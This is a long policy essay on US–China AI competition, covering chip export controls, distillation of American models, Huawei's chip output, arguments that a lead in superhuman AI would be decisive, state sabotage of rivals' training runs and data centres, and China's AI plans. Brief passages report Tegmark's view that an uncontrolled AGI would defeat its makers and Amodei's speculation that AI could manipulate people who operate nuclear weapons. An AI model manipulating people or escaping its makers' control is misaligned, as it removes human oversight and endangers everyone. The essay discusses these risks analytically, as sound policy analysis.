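DeepSeek had built R1 on top of V3, using H800s for both. It reported that V3's final training run took about two months on 2,048 of these chips, and that renting them for that time would have cost $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, so DeepSeek spent much more than that on developing V3.

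Critics of the controls took R1 as proof that the policy had failed. More than two years after the controls began, a Chinese company had built a model nearly as good as the best American ones, using chips that Nvidia had modified for China. The critics thought that Chinese engineers had become more efficient because chips were scarce, and that the United States had given up sales for very little benefit.

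Supporters of the controls replied that BIS had banned the H800 in October 2023, too late to stop DeepSeek from using those it already had. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that month that export controls had become more important, because AI companies would spend any savings from efficiency on training better models.

The timing favours the supporters, but the critics have a good point about quantity, since export controls are unlikely to keep 2,048 chips out of a country the size of China. Epoch AI's smuggling report mentions a dealer who described a single order of 2,000 chips in 2024.

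Chinese developers have continued to do well with relatively little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about five months older. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as K2.5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. This is evidence against the simplest argument for denying China chips, which is that a country with a tenth of the compute will have much worse models. It does not show that Moonshot could have matched GPT-5 by itself, because Chinese developers can learn from American models.

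### Learning from American models

In distillation, developers use a strong "teacher" model's answers to train a weaker "student". The technique is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes one such project from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

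Distillation saves compute because the teacher model has to solve a hard problem only once, and the student model's developers can reuse the answer. The student does not gain all the teacher's abilities, and it still needs its own chips.

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing this through fraudulent accounts. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and they are a poor measure of how much the Chinese models improved. The Shanghai project used only a few thousand answers, and many of the exchanges Anthropic counted may have been of little use.

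An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Benchmark scores can't show which account is right, because a model can reach the same score through distillation or through its developer's own technical progress.

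If the official is right, a short lag partly reflects how quickly Chinese companies can learn from each new American model. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. A developer that learns this way could stay a few months behind indefinitely but would struggle to take the lead. The lag would also grow if American companies blocked distillation, even with no change in China's chip supply.

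### Huawei and SMIC

Huawei's output is rising quickly but is still much smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 would be equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the high end of the estimate's range.

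Individual Huawei chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, the company's best chip, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC makes these chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's new Rubin chips use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

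Memory is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by calculating how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

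About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. These projections depend on how fast ChangXin Memory Technologies can expand, and a breakthrough at the company would change them considerably.

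On this evidence, the limits on chipmaking machines and memory are working better than the limits on finished chips. Huang was roughly right that Huawei makes millions of chips, if he was counting more than one year's output. But Patel's estimate that China could produce a tenth as much computing power as the United States now looks too high.

Huawei can partly compensate by linking 384 Ascend chips into a single fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Yet its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Horinger site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment.

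Those who wanted to keep China dependent on American chips were right that Huawei would benefit at home. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI compute in the year to April 2026, at least by rated speed, after official sales of Nvidia's chips paused. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the food delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. But in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

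The memory shortage also weakens Sacks's claim that H200 sales would take sales from Huawei, since Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

### Have the controls helped Chinese open models spread?

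A developer who cannot count on American chips or services has a reason to prefer models that anyone can download and run. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this preference on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, copies of a project that programmers make to work on themselves, in the weeks around four American policy decisions. These were the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

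Forks (copies) of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers the researchers classed as Chinese, or about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The rise was 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference was largest around the time of the export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also published more on ways to save compute, such as shrinking models to run on weaker chips.

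This fits the idea that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers did not know where the developers lived, so they counted every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so this would include the whole European working day and the morning on the American East Coast. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and programmers would have rushed to copy projects connected with it even without the rule.

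The finding about research papers has a similar problem. The researchers compared the numbers of Chinese and American papers on efficiency, so China's lead would have grown if it had published more about AI in general. They describe all these results as associations and do not claim that the controls caused them. China's government had also encouraged open-source software since at least 2015, well before the controls.

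Jin and colleagues found better evidence that Chinese models have spread to the United States. American researchers, including those at companies, mentioned models such as Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers about as often as Chinese researchers did. But the models rarely appeared in American patents. That could mean companies avoid Chinese models in their products, or that their lawyers prefer not to name them.

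None of this measures use in Africa or the Middle East, where Huang feared that the spread of Chinese models would also spread Huawei's chips. So far the models and the chips seem only loosely connected, because most Chinese open models can run on Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that popular models have begun to run on Chinese chips as well. But Huawei cannot export many chips while it cannot meet demand at home.

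### Why the effect of the controls is hard to measure

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without chip controls. American open models offer a partial comparison, because their makers can buy any chip they can afford. Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is clearly not the only factor. But the strongest American developers keep their best models closed, so the comparison provides little evidence of what Moonshot could do with Amazon's chips.

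The controls also had large gaps. China legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to almost half of the compute in China at the end of 2025. This figure is consistent with both the view that the controls failed and the view that the United States never properly tried them. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, so part of China's shortage was its own choice.

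Stockpiles delayed the effects of the controls. DeepSeek was still using H800s more than a year after BIS banned them, and Huawei was still building chips with memory it had bought before December 2024. The full effect of the memory controls may therefore appear only in 2027, by which time China may be making much more memory of its own.

A delayed model release can have several causes. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

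## The claim that the first to build superhuman AI wins

Some influential people in the American debate expect the first country to build AI far more capable than any human to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In most markets, a company that trails its rivals by a few months can still do well, but they think even a short lead in AI could permanently settle the balance of power.

### What a decisive strategic advantage is

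The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination".

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could defeat even a nuclear power without serious losses. Most leads are much weaker. Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, but a customer who dislikes its prices can turn to AMD. A country with a military edge will probably win a war, but usually with some losses, and an enemy with nuclear weapons can still deter it. Dominance, the goal of Trump's AI Action Plan, only means setting the terms on which others use a technology. ASML has roughly that position in extreme ultraviolet lithography, but this does not enable the Netherlands to defeat other countries militarily.

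Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the runner-up is behind. If the transition takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader completes the transition before the runner-up begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through it at once.

American politicians rarely specify which kind of lead they mean. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025) points out that for years it was unclear whether people who talked about an AI race meant world domination or ordinary economic competition.

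### The argument for being first

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning step by step in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They call it the "dominance doctrine", although it predicts something much stronger than the dominance in the Action Plan.

The argument begins with a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is only a few years away. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of current trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

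These systems would then take over AI research, and the number of human experts would no longer limit progress. Even a shortage of chips or energy might ease if AI could design faster chips. Better models would do better research, so the leader's models would pull further ahead of everyone else's.

The leader would turn this ability into power. Amadori and colleagues list missile defences that could undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge drone swarms, and automated industries that can produce weapons very quickly. The leader could use these to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and keep its position indefinitely.

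If the winner were a dictatorship, its rule might never end. The democracies must therefore get there first.

This conclusion also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. People who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence often agree with the rest of the argument but think nobody would win.

### The commission, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, the kind of fixed lead that Sullivan rejected the following year. It also saw the rivalry as a conflict of values, and cited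 China's use of AI to watch its own people. The commission was describing a long competition for military, economic and scientific strength, and its argument did not depend on anyone building superhuman AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the full argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought automated researchers could then fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive at that speed. As an example of a decisive lead, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He expected the U.S. government to take charge of building superintelligence, much as it had built the atomic bomb.

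Aschenbrenner called China "a formidable adversary" and did not assume that the United States would win. If an American victory became certain, he wanted Washington to offer Beijing a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the technology's spread.

Amodei agrees with much of this but cares more about what kind of government wins. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned of a "runaway advantage" if each generation of AI builds the next. Five months later, he wrote that an army three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

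His company is more careful about the word "race". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) objects that the word suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest in which democracies should aim to be 12 to 24 months ahead. But Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into "a durable lead in AI itself", which comes close to a finish line. The company competes with Chinese developers and would profit from a wider gap, so its forecasts need some independent support.

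### Amodei's bargain with the rest of the world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente", or friendly understanding between states. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critique by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the plan at length.

In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would first secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick"), while offering a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits than to "fight a superior foe".

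Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei's plan revives part of the hope behind engagement, although Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes him as saying that American policymakers had expected free trade to liberalise China and that this "very much didn't happen". Clinton expected growth to change China's politics from within, whereas Amodei would make the benefits conditional and back the offer with superior force. The research that found growth had little effect on democracy is therefore not evidence against his plan, which relies on governments' fear of being left behind.

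Corr, who supports the plan, adds a stage that is much closer to engagement. China would first receive AI's benefits in return for ending its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would bring about democratic reform themselves. The experiment with Beijing students gives reason to doubt this, because reading foreign news did not make them plan to confront the government. An AI assistant might hold people's interest better than a newsletter, but Beijing decides which assistants its citizens can legally use.

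It is also hard to see why China's leaders would accept such a bargain. China joined the WTO in 2001 on terms that made it richer and left the Communist Party in charge. Amodei's bargain would instead make China permanently weaker than a coalition that could later withdraw the benefits. Aschenbrenner's offer is easier to accept because it promises noninterference, though a country able to overpower all others could safely break that promise. Amodei has since described, without fully endorsing, the view that people cannot accept autocracy once AI is powerful. A Chinese leader who read this would have little reason to expect the bargain to leave him in office.

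*Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a gentler and more detailed version of the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another against hostile AI, and coordinate their safety rules and drug approvals. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. China could join in principle, but it would have to dismantle much of its surveillance system.

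The plan depends on other countries trusting the United States to supply their AI, and the US government soon gave them a reason not to. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published the essay on 11 June, and the next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign users in general, not only those in hostile countries.

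### One contest or several

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputes the idea that there is a single prize. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that the two countries are competing in several areas at once, including the best models, the chips and data centres that run them, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025).

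Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper technology around the world and builds AI into machines. He thinks Trump's decision to allow H200 sales made this more likely. He also wants the United States to work with China on the dangers they share, which would make little sense if one of them were about to win outright.

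This describes the competition of 2026 well, but Aschenbrenner could reply that it applies only before AGI. Superhuman AI, he could argue, would work on robots, factories and weapons as well as on language models, so a lead in models would spread to everything else. Anthropic makes a milder form of this claim when it lists four fronts of competition and calls the intelligence of the models the most important. The disagreement is therefore about how far superhuman research can make up for weakness elsewhere. A better American drone design, for example, would still need a factory to build it. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. China also adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

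### How much a few months are worth

Faster research lets the leader achieve more during its lead, but it does not by itself make the lead longer. If the follower takes the same path three months later, it stays three months behind however fast both of them go.

The table shows how much progress a lead of a given length represents, measured in time at the old pace of research. Three months is near the low end of recent estimates of China's lag, 12 and 24 months are the ends of Anthropic's target range, and the tenfold research speed comes from Aschenbrenner.

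| Lead on the calendar | Research at the old pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| 24 months | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |

If AI makes AI research ten times faster, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, close to the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen. A two-year lead equals 20 years, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate for the Gulf War. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

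In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work because it wrote much of the company's code. He thought AI might be able to build its successors by itself within one or two years. But faster coding helps research only as much as coding was slowing it down. If researchers spend half their time on code, a machine that writes it instantly will only double their speed, and they will still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

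Even a doubling would fall far short of Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup. Drexel writes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that many researchers who are otherwise bullish about AI increasingly doubt that a system will start improving itself faster than people could improve it. Their doubts are only opinions, and the pace could change quickly if AI became able to do the parts of research that people still do.

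Imitation could also shrink the lead. Drexel describes China as an "aggressive fast follower" and doubts that either country will stay far enough ahead to dominate for long. In a recent example from Graylin, Anthropic's Mythos seemed to give the United States a large advantage in hacking, but within weeks OpenAI was selling the public a model that performed about as well on new benchmarks, and reports suggested that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos.

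Those cases are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI is an American company with enormous amounts of compute, so its success does not show that a Chinese company could have done the same. A leader that expected a decisive advantage could also keep its best models to itself, so that Chinese developers could not learn from the models' answers. They would have to steal the model or discover the methods independently, and if progress were ten times faster, they would have to do this again every few weeks. The possibility of imitation is a strong objection if AI keeps improving at about its current speed, but a much weaker one if research suddenly accelerates.

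### From better models to military power

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology, uses this precedent to question whether an American lab could keep superintelligence to itself. He expects Chinese labs to follow closely unless the advantage is "decisive immediately". Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (2026) and argues that being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, which would have gone very differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered so much in the Cold War.

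Roggeveen concludes that AI is a race only if it will be a "super weapon" more important than nuclear weapons, and if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival. The first condition seems to matter more than the second. If AI could let one country overpower all the others, a cautious government would want to avoid coming second even in peacetime, because it could not be sure the peace would last.

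Time is a more practical obstacle. A leader might do two and a half years of research in three months, but it would have only those three months to turn the results into working weapons. Graylin writes that the American armed forces can take more than a year to approve a model for their most sensitive work. He cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. He thinks the United States could lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it attacked immediately with untested systems.

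Governments can waive their own procedures in an emergency, so the delay in approving models is weaker evidence than Graylin suggests. Anthropic expects a government to put new abilities into use within weeks. That is believable for hacking, which needs only software and computers, but much less so for a billion drones or a new missile defence, which need factories, materials and testing. If anyone does turn a short lead into a decisive one, it will most likely be through cyberattacks.

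Nuclear weapons also complicate the claim, because a country facing defeat could threaten to use them. Amodei is not sure this threat would keep working. Powerful AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let a government take over another country gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that AI may not be able to do any of this but considers the stakes too high to rely on that.

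His caution is reasonable for a country that fears being attacked. A country planning to attack would need far more confidence, because one submarine it missed could destroy several of its cities. AI might therefore make deterrence less reliable without giving any country enough of an advantage to risk an attack.

### Would a democratic winner be better?

Amodei fears a Chinese lead most because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI could remove this limit. Evidence from China modestly fits his concern, since police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers.

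He does not think AI inherently favours democracy, as early enthusiasts believed the internet did. He also ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most serious danger, because a handful of officials with a drone army could act without soldiers' cooperation. He wants strict limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. His case for a democratic victory is much stronger if these limits are in place first, and he says some existing safeguards are already eroding.

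Drexel questions whether the winner's values would spread. British law, language and ideas spread around the world with the country's industrial power. But American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, and China still turned its part into a system of censorship and surveillance. An American lead in AI might not advance American values unless someone deliberately worked to promote them.

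Tegmark thinks neither the United States nor China would win a race to AGI. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and he thinks an uncontrolled system would defeat its makers along with their rivals. He would let both countries develop tools that people can control, but hold back AGI until its makers could show it was safe.

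Amodei agrees that losing control is a real danger but rejects the view that it is inevitable. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he still worried about a race, especially an evenly matched one, because neither country would then have a reason to stop. A clear lead would at least let the leader slow down. This argument will not convince people who think control is likely to fail, since a leader with extra time may still not know how to use it. Those more worried about permanent dictatorship will be more willing to take the risk.

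### Sabotage before anyone wins

The argument for being first largely leaves out what the losing side would do before the winner succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the three accept that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spanish. They argue that, for this reason, no major power would wait for a rival to get it.

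A threatened country could begin by spying on the leading project, then secretly tamper with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They oppose a secret government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence, because it would be provocative and hard to hide.

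A simple calculation shows why a rival might attack. Sabotage is worthwhile when:

s × p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the leading project will produce a decisive strategic advantage, L is what the rival would lose if that happened, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C is the rival's expected loss from attempting sabotage, including from retaliation. If p is 20% and s is 30%, sabotage makes sense whenever C is less than 6% of L. Anyone who accepts the argument for being first must think that p is high and L is enormous. If Aschenbrenner persuades Chinese leaders of that argument, they will have more reason to sabotage the American project, which makes his plan more dangerous for the United States.

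Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem. He wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, but only after it was clear that the United States would win. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to act before that point.

The threat of sabotage may still be a poor way to keep the peace. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a dangerous advance in AI research might look like ordinary work in a data centre. A government could therefore attack on a false alarm or notice the danger too late. Bombing a data centre on American soil would be an act of war, so China might not carry out the threat, and a cyberattack might cause only a short delay.

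A short delay could be enough, however, if the lead is short. A rival three months behind could catch up by shutting down the leader's data centres for three months, while one two years behind would have to shut them down for two years. This supports Anthropic's preference for a long lead. But a long lead takes time to build, and China would have the most to gain from sabotage while the gap was still small enough to close.

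## How China describes the contest

Americans who argue for being first assume that China has the same goal. Chinese leaders' own account of the rivalry is much older than AI, and it starts from the fear that the United States wants to end Communist Party rule.

### Peaceful evolution

In the late 1950s John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, spoke of encouraging communist countries to change from within. Bo Yibo, a former finance minister, recalls in *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'* (1991) that Mao Zedong asked his secretary for the speeches and discussed them with a few senior colleagues in Hangzhou in November 1959. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had criticised Mao's policies, and Bo thinks Mao wrongly took this as a combined attack by enemies at home and abroad.

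The Chinese Communist Party came to use the term "peaceful evolution" for the danger that Western governments would use trade, culture and ideas to end communist rule without a war. Deng Xiaoping, who had opened China's economy, raised this danger again in November 1989, five months after the killings around Tiananmen Square. He told a foreign visitor that the West was fighting a third world war without gun smoke. In 2013 an internal party paper, usually called Document No. 9, warned officials against constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism.

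In a speech in March 2000, Clinton told Americans that China's WTO membership would loosen the party's hold on workers' lives and that the internet would spread liberty. To a party official who had learned to fear peaceful evolution, this would have sounded like an admission that America intended it. He could accept the whole argument and conclude that trade with America was a threat. Johnston's evidence that American officials rarely counted on political reform would not have reassured him much, since Clinton openly hoped for it.

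The party joined the WTO despite its fear of peaceful evolution, betting that it could gain the trade and keep out Western political ideas. So far it has mostly succeeded. The fear is also useful to officials because it lets them treat a Chinese critic as a tool of foreigners, even when the complaint is about unpaid wages.

### Cyber sovereignty

Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each government may decide how the internet works within its borders, without interference from other countries. The Chinese government set it out in a white paper, *The Internet in China*, in June 2010, less than five months after Hillary Clinton's speech on internet freedom. Xi Jinping expanded on it at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, where he said that countries should respect one another's choice of internet rules and that none should seek hegemony online.

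Part of this is ordinary. Germany bans Nazi propaganda online, and few people think American law should override that ban. Chinese officials also had good reason to distrust networks run by American companies after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from those networks.

Sovereignty is a claim that one state makes against other states, so it does not protect a Chinese blogger from the Chinese government or answer Hillary Clinton's objection to how governments treat their own citizens. If Beijing was behind the hacking that Google reported in 2010, China has not always respected other states' sovereignty either.

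### Self-reliance and the charge of containment

Chinese officials call some foreign technologies *qia bozi*, meaning that whoever controls them can seize China by the neck. The policy of self-reliance is meant to reduce this vulnerability by replacing foreign technology with domestic technology in critical fields. In April 2016 Xi said that a company that depends on foreign core technology is like a house built on someone else's foundations and may not survive a storm, however large and beautiful it is. Two years later Washington cut ZTE off from American suppliers. Within days *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, began a series on 35 technologies that China could not make well enough, starting with lithography machines.

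American controls therefore sped up a policy that already existed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made this argument to a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He described the chip effort as "Manhattan Project-like" and reported that Chinese products made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023.

The Chinese government relies heavily on prices to move customers to domestic technology. Charles Sun of Yale notes in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese system priced at 120 would count as 96 and beat a foreign one priced at 100. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

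China's push for self-reliance has so far applied much more to chips than to models. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware but have not put similar pressure on them to stop distilling foreign models. That makes sense if the worry is about being cut off, because a company that has already learned from an American model would keep what it learned even if it lost access.

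In March 2023 Xi said publicly that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. Chinese diplomats make the same charge in more formal language. After reports in July 2026 that senators would add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

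"Containment" is a fair description of U.S. chip policy, since Sullivan wanted the largest lead possible and offered no terms on which the controls would end. But it goes too far as a description of the whole relationship. Americans still buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Chinese goods a year, whereas the United States traded very little with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

### The AI plans from 2017 to 2026

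American officials who say that China wants to dominate AI usually cite the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for building a "first-mover advantage" and included national defence among the uses of AI. But it acknowledged that China lacked original results in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

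The plan's 2030 goal included a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, so China passed the 2030 figure five years early and tripled the 400 billion planned for 2025, though officials may have changed what they count as the core industry. The industry's size did not make China the leader in AI, as the best Chinese models were still months behind.

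Eight years later, the State Council was writing mostly about adoption. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the document behind AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These may be easier to reach than they look, because a person who owns a phone with an AI assistant might count as an adopter even if they hardly use it. The State Council also wanted AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security".

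The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published three days after Trump's AI Action Plan, is addressed to the rest of the world. It describes AI as an international public good, makes the United Nations the main channel for governing it and promises help to poorer countries. It names no rival, but two of its principles serve Chinese interests directly. "Respecting national sovereignty" protects China's right to censor chatbots, and the "technology barriers" to be removed presumably include American chip controls.

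At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Most are in Asia and Africa, but they also include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

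Xi presented the organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, as a response to fears among the poorer countries of the Global South that they will be left behind. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. But Caixin (2026) points out that the organisation is outside the UN system, which is hard to reconcile with the previous year's praise for the UN as the main channel. The organisation is too new for anyone to know how much power China will have over the other members. That will depend on who funds it and writes its standards.

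The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy until 2030, brings these themes together. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told DigiChina that it mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation, the government warns of "hegemony and power politics" and promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. It also wants to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

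Commentators have read the plan in different ways. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds its tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. Many researchers quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) saw confidence in it. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials were mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

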